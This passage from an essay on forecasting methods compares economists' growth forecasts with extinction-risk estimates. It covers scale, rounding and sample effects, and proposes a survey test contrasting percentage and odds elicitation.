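Most of these problems affect forecasts of economic growth much less. Statistical agencies define and publish growth figures, and everyone states them as annual percentages. Even the public's median forecast for the late 2020s, 2.4%, was within 0.1 percentage points of the economists' median. A forecast of zero growth also fits on the same scale as the rest.

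Economists also forecast growth by adding components, while forecasters estimate extinction risk by multiplying probabilities. If one economist's figures for growth in productivity and in hours worked are both twice another's, the total is only twice as high, rather than four times. Such differences compound only in long-range forecasts of income.

Rounding affects growth forecasts and extinction estimates about equally. If economists rounded to the nearest half point, the rounding would account for about 4% of the variance in the growth study, compared with 3% for extinction estimates rounded to powers of ten.

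Who responds also matters in economic surveys, but it affects growth forecasts less. The median forecasts from FRI's two samples of economists differed by only a tenth for growth under rapid AI progress, but by a factor of two for the chance of such progress.

Researchers could make a fairer comparison by asking economists for the chance that US growth will exceed 8% in some future period, with half asked for percentages and half for odds, alongside examples of rare events. If the two halves gave very different answers, the problem would lie in judging rare events of any kind. If their answers barely differed, economists' long experience with growth figures might be making them less sensitive to how the question is asked. The same test on experts in AI and nuclear war would show whether they are also less sensitive to it.
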